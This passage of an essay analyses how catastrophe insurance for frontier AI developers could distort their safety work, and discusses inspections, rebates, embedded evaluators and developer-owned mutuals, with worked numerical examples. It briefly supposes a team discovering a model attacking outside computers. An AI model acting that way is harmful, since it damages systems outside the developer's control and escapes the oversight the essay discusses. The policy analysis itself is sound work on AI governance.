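The result for the voluntary policy depends less on how much harm the research prevents. If a company could save $1 million by not employing a researcher and employs her anyway, her work must be worth at least $1 million to it, whether because it prevents losses, pleases customers or matters to the people in charge. Ten such researchers are worth at least $10 million to the company in their current work and $3 million if they do evaluations instead, so a $6 million credit can't make up the difference. But if the company has fixed the size of its safety team in advance, the manager can't save a salary by dropping a project. The manager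 might then give up ten researchers' current work for a credit worth much less than the researchers cost.

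## Insurance terms that could reduce the neglect

In the example with a fixed safety team, a $40 million credit leads a frontier developer to move ten researchers from interpretability to evaluations, and expected harm rises by $90 million a year. An insurer that foresaw this could offer a smaller credit for the documents or make the developer bear more of the loss. It could also try to reward the work that the documents leave out, but that is harder.

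### Smaller credits and a larger retained share

A smaller credit for evaluations could remove the incentive to move researchers away from safety work that the insurer cannot verify. Moving them costs the developer $9 million, its 10% share of the extra harm, so an $8 million credit would not make the move worthwhile. But the insurer has to set the credit without knowing what the research is worth. A credit small enough to keep a conscientious developer from moving its researchers may also be too small to persuade a careless developer to run any evaluations.

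Increasing the retained share, which is the portion of any harm that the developer pays for itself, would also discourage neglect by making it more expensive. The developer would turn down the $40 million credit if it bore more than 44% of the harm. Unlike a credit, a retained share also gives the developer a reason to do safety work that the insurer can't see.

The table uses the earlier example of a developer with $100 billion in assets and a $2 billion policy. It shows how much of each loss the developer would bear with no deductible, with a $1 billion deductible, and with a term that makes it pay half of the first $2 billion.

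| Loss | No deductible | $1bn deductible | Pays half of the first $2bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5bn | 0% | 67% | 50% |
| $20bn | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| $2tn | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Either term restores the developer's reason to prevent the smallest loss, but doesn't change its incentive to prevent the largest, which takes everything it owns. Retention therefore helps least where the critics' case is strongest.

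Some scholars think a deductible is simply less insurance and shouldn't count as a tool against moral hazard. Trout replies that even a small deductible can have an outsized effect, because people's behavior doesn't change in proportion to how much cover they have. The evidence he cites comes from health insurance, and a company with a finance department may behave differently from a patient deciding whether to see a doctor.

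Retention can also reward a developer for lowering its liability without lowering harm. Trout points out that a company can do this by, for example, destroying records of its own negligence. The more of each judgment a developer bears, the more it gains from doing so. And if it can't pay its share after an accident, the victims don't receive that money.

### What nuclear inspectors look at

Broad inspection can let insurers verify some safety work that they otherwise couldn't. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool that covers US nuclear plants against claims from the public, has the most developed inspection system. According to *Engineering for Safety*, ANI's engineers follow a plant through design, construction and operation. They recommend changes that would make an accident less likely or less harmful, and help investigate claims.

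The inspections cover practices as well as equipment. The practices ANI lists include how plants protect workers from radiation and manage what they release into the environment. The people who set a plant's Engineering Rating Factor, the score that adjusts its premium, have inspected the plant in person, so the operator can't earn a good score by sending in a certificate.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after the Three Mile Island accident, inspects the same plants separately. Its teams include staff on loan from other operators, who can tell a well-run control room from one that has only been made to look good for the inspection. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures operators' own property, considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums.

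It is hard to say how many accidents any of this has prevented. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) examines nuclear insurance's effect on safety through the history of the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law that set up the present system. But the federal regulator also inspects every plant, so no plants are inspected only by insurers. Trout notes that nuclear insurers have been keeping more of the risk and passing less to reinsurers. That suggests they trust their own pricing, but it doesn't show that they make plants safer.

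Pollution insurance is a rough comparison. In the studies Trout reviews, cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to increase harm, while cover for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to reduce it. He thinks insurers try harder when one loss could hurt them badly. If so, insurers covering catastrophic AI risks should be better inspectors than those covering everyday errors.

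A team of five inspectors at $1 million each would cost 2.5% of the $200 million premium assumed for compulsory cover, but 17–28% of the premium for voluntary cover. Five such teams would also take 25 experts from a small pool, including some who would otherwise be doing the research the insurer wants to protect. Trout adds that courts can hold insurers liable when they take on serious safety work for their customers, which gives insurers a reason to look less closely.

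Nuclear inspectors also know more about how a reactor can fail than anyone knows about how a frontier model can. An AI inspector could judge fairly well whether a team investigates odd results, but much less well whether its research will ever prove useful. Even a rough grade would help. In the earlier measure of distortion, giving hard-to-verify work half the weight of documents raised the cosine from 0.32 to 0.71.

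### Rebates that depend on trust

An insurer may learn things about a developer's safety work that it can't turn into a grade. It could promise a rebate at renewal if it judges that the developer was careful overall that year. No court could enforce this promise, so the developer would have to trust the insurer to keep it.

George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy analysed promises like this in 1994. In their model, an employer promises a bonus based on its own opinion of a worker's contribution. The employer could claim to be disappointed and keep the money, but the worker would never trust it again. It therefore pays only if the future value of that trust exceeds the bonus.

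Suppose an insurer has promised a developer a $2 million rebate, and keeping the developer's trust earns the insurer an extra $300,000 a year in profit. At an interest rate of 10%, a relationship that lasts indefinitely is worth $3 million, so the insurer pays the rebate. If there is a 30% chance each year that the developer leaves for a rival, the relationship is worth only about $500,000, and the insurer does better by breaking its promise. Competition between insurers usually helps customers, but it makes this kind of reward harder to sustain.

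Baker, Gibbons and Murphy also found that a better objective measure can undermine trust. If the two sides can fall back on a good formula after a quarrel, the insurer loses less by cheating than it would if the fallback were a poor formula that left both sides much worse off. Better published safety scores could therefore make insurers rely less on judgement, including judgement about work that the scores still miss.

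To avoid this problem, the insurer could commit to paying out a fixed sum, say $10 million a year, and decide only how to divide it among its customers. It would then gain nothing by giving everyone a bad report. But each developer would gain when a rival did badly, which would discourage them from sharing safety research, and with five customers any favouritism would be obvious.

### Random checks and undisclosed weights

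An insurer could pick five odd test results at random from last year's logs and ask what the team did about each. This is harder for a developer to prepare for than a visit it knows about. A team that followed up only one odd result in five would have about a 0.03% chance of having followed up all five in the sample, compared with 33% for a team that followed up four in five. The check only covers work that left some record, so it misses conversations that nobody wrote down.

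In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues study when a closer inspection is worth paying for. In their example, a customer buys computer code from an AI service and can compile it almost for free, which catches gross faults, or pay an expert to read it.

Inspection can cost as much as the gain it makes possible. In one of the paper's cases, effort costs the supplier 1 and is worth 2 to the customer, the free test reveals nothing, and an expert charges 1 to inspect the work. The supplier and customer would together gain 1 if they could trust each other, but paying the expert would leave them with no gain. An insurer might be in the same position with a small vendor of AI agents.

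Checking at random is cheaper. Suppose extra care costs Alder, the invented developer, $500,000 a year, and an inspector judges developers correctly 80% of the time. To make care worthwhile, the penalty for a bad report has to be $3.3 million if she visits one year in four, or $16.7 million if she visits one year in twenty. A careful developer still sometimes gets a bad report by mistake, so it pays an average penalty of $167,000 a year in both cases. The insurer can take that amount off the basic premium.

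Garbuz and colleagues show that the principal can always save a little more by inspecting less often and making more money depend on each inspection, so no best contract exists. One does exist if the principal cannot commit to inspection probabilities in advance, or if the payment after an inspection can never be higher than the payment without one, so that an inspection can only lower the payment. If the most Alder could lose was a $2 million credit, the insurer would have to inspect Alder in at least 42% of years.

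Such a limit suits insurance because companies often buy cover to make their costs predictable. Few finance directors would accept a 1% chance each year of a $16.7 million surcharge on a policy worth about $1 million. An insurer could avoid most of this risk by visiting every year and choosing at random what to examine.

An insurer could also keep its scoring weights secret. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer modelled this kind of secrecy in 2018. The agent in their model knows which of two tasks is easier and will concentrate on that task if the rewards are known. If the agent dislikes risk and doesn't know which task will count for more, it hedges by doing some of both.

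The method works only if the developer dislikes risk. A developer that cares only about averages values an even chance of a $40 million credit the same as a certain $20 million, so hiding the weights wouldn't change its plans. The insurer must also be able to score each task eventually, because a secret weight on something nobody can measure has no effect. A developer might also fairly object that it can't improve without knowing what the insurer wants.

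### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who is there all year is harder to impress with appearances than a visitor, which is another reason to doubt the premise that some safety work can't be verified.

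Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that tests of a finished model miss the damage a dangerous model may do inside the company long before release. They also miss the procedures on which much of the risk depends, such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to alarms. Alder differs from its careless rival Birch in these procedures. Apollo has been preparing to provide embedded evaluators itself, so it has an interest in concluding that they are necessary.

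Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. It first named Accenture, a consulting company, as an evaluator. It then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the company for its choice of partners and for acting voluntarily, but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He hopes it is a first step. OpenAI describes it as fulfilling the White House accord of September, which is a weaker commitment.

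None of these arrangements appears to involve an insurer. An insurer could use them by setting a premium in advance for each possible verdict, as it might for its own inspector's grades. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a suitable format, in which the developer makes specific claims about safety and the evaluators try to verify or refute them in public. An insurer could base a premium on a claim such as "we investigate every alert within a day." However, the developer would choose the claims and might choose ones that are easy to meet.

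Who should pay embedded evaluators is unsettled. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Insurers could pay instead, out of premiums. They would also have reasons to want a favourable report on a valued customer, but they would have to pay part of the claims if the report was wrong.

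Evaluators also have limited time. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says METR's team has six people, too few to audit a frontier laboratory. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. An insurer reading METR's report would need to know which parts of the company the team did not examine.

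Evaluators depend on staff who talk to them openly. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, if premiums depended on evaluators' verdicts, managers would have one more reason to worry about what staff tell evaluators. INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential, which encourages candour but prevents the public scrutiny that Apollo wants.

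### Keeping researchers away from the paperwork

If separate teams handle the safety work that insurers can verify and the work they cannot, the two kinds of work no longer compete for the same people's effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it is best to give easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones to different workers, even if the workers are identical. In their model, it is also never best to make both workers responsible for the same task.

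A credit can still influence the size of each team, so the insurer could make it conditional on employing a minimum number of interpretability researchers. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the logic using employees who do personal business at work. An employer can encourage a task by paying for it or by restricting the activities that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom expect more restrictions where performance is hard to measure. A ban on personal phone calls is easier to enforce than a rule limiting them to 2% of the day.

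By the same reasoning, "interpretability staff may not prepare documents for the insurer" is a better condition than "interpretability staff should spend most of their time on research". But a company can satisfy either one by changing job titles. A fixed minimum for research time protects bad research as well as good, and it may stop a developer from moving people to an urgent problem when it should, such as after a team discovers a model attacking outside computers.

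The insurer could instead run the evaluations itself. The developer would provide access to the model and a few hours of help, and its safety team could carry on with its work. AIUC already runs the technical tests behind its certificate this way. Running evaluations costs the insurer more than reading a report, and it doesn't add to the supply of experts. If the insurer hires its evaluators from the developer's interpretability team, the credit will still have moved researchers from interpretability to evaluations.

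### Research that insurers pay for

Insurers have sometimes paid for safety research directly. Trout gives the example of car insurers, who developed crash tests long before the US government's road safety agency did and later lobbied to make airbags compulsory. Such funding leaves the credit for observable safety measures unchanged and is meant to replace the safety work that the credit displaces.

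The sums needn't be large. If five frontier developers each paid $200 million a year for compulsory cover, 1% of their combined premiums would be $10 million, enough for ten researchers at the cost assumed earlier. That would replace the researchers that one developer moved, but not those moved by all five.

Insurers would have little commercial reason to pay for research, however. Suppose research could halve the chance of the $2 trillion loss, from 0.02% to 0.01% a year. That would reduce expected harm by $200 million a year but save an insurer with a $2 billion limit only $200,000. Rivals would share even that saving, since anyone can use a published method. Trout expects a monopoly insurer to invest more because it keeps the whole saving, and cites evidence that monopoly insurers spend more on preventing losses. But a monopoly pays nothing above its policy limit, so a law would probably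 have to require the spending.

He also identifies a legal reason for an insurer not to want better safety methods. Under a negligence rule, a company is liable only if it was less careful than it should have been, and courts often judge this by what the rest of the industry does. When one developer adopts a new safety method, the others can look negligent. An insurer that covers all of them might therefore prefer to bring the least careful developers up to the current standard without raising it. Strict liability removes this reason because it makes a company pay for harm however careful it was.

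Somebody has to decide which research to fund, whoever pays for it. The insurer would be no better at judging an interpretability project as a funder than as an inspector, but it could give long grants with few conditions and rely on researchers who care about the subject. Those researchers would also need access to frontier models, which only the developers can provide.

### A mutual owned by developers

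A mutual, an insurer owned by the developers it covers, could combine several of these remedies. The developers would lend it engineers and get back any surplus if claims were low. They would know what safety problems to look for and would share the losses from any they missed. Trout reports that scholars broadly agree that mutuals suffer less from moral hazard than insurers owned by outside investors, and that nearly all the prominent cases of insurers succeeding as private regulators involve mutuals.

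He suggests that governments push AI developers to form a mutual by requiring them to carry catastrophe cover and threatening to make the insurance industry provide it through a joint pool, as the industry does for nuclear plants. The pool would charge more than a mutual, so the developers would have a reason to set up a mutual first.

Members might tolerate one another's carelessness. Suppose five developers share all claims equally, and carelessness at one of them raises the yearly chance of a $2 billion claim from 1% to 3%. That adds $40 million to expected yearly claims, or $8 million for each member. A member that expected a strict rule against such carelessness to cost it more than $8 million, perhaps by delaying its own next model, would vote against it. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme without penalties, improved more slowly than comparable companies.

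Nuclear operators have more at stake in one another's conduct. According to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the owners of 95 reactors must contribute to a second layer of cover after a serious accident at any of them. They owe up to $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in all, plus a further 5% if that isn't enough. An operator with ten reactors could therefore owe more than $1.5 billion for another operator's accident. A similar rule for AI would give each developer a stronger reason to insist on inspections, although $15 billion is still small compared with the worst losses.

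Rivalry could make an AI mutual harder to run. When INPO began, most American utilities had local monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping another plant. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and staff. They would hesitate to let a competitor's engineer see how they train their models, and a member might vote for a harsh report on a rival to slow it down. The mutual could address this by giving its own inspectors the final say on grades, with no member vote, but it would then lose some of the knowledge that borrowed engineers bring.

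### Two remedies at the example developer

The example of the developer with ten researchers to move shows how inspection and retention work together. As before, its safety team has a fixed size, moving the researchers raises expected harm by $90 million, and the credit is worth $40 million. Suppose the insurer now gives half the credit for the documents and half for a good grade from an inspector who examines the interpretability work. The inspector grades correctly 80% of the time, so the developer has an 80% chance of the second $20 million if it leaves the researchers where they are and a 20% chance if it moves them.

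Moving them earns the developer $20 million for the documents but costs it $12 million on average in lost grades. The developer also bears its share of the extra harm, which is $9 million at a 10% share and $18 million at 20%.

| Terms | Developer's gain from moving ten researchers | What it does | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for documents only, bears 10% | $31m | Moves them | +$90m |
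| Credit for documents only, bears 20% | $22m | Moves them | +$90m |
| Half the credit for the grade, bears 10% | −$1m | Leaves them | None |
| Half the credit for the grade, bears 20% | −$10m | Leaves them | None |

Doubling the retained share achieves nothing by itself here, but it lets the inspection work with a much less accurate inspector. With a 10% share, the inspector has to be right more than 77.5% of the time to keep the researchers in place, but with a 20% share 55% is enough, which is only slightly better than chance.

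A minimum staffing rule would also have prevented the move, and at lower cost. But the developer could have met the rule by keeping ten people on the interpretability payroll and having them write documents instead. An inspector would have a fair chance of noticing this.

If the research guards mainly against losses far beyond the developer's assets, no deductible can raise the developer's share of them above about 5%. Moving the researchers then adds only $4.5 million to the developer's expected losses, and the developer gains $3.5 million from the move even if half the credit is tied to the grade. The insurer can correct this by offering $17 million for the documents and $23 million for the grade. The developer would then lose $1.3 million by moving the researchers, so it would leave them where they are.
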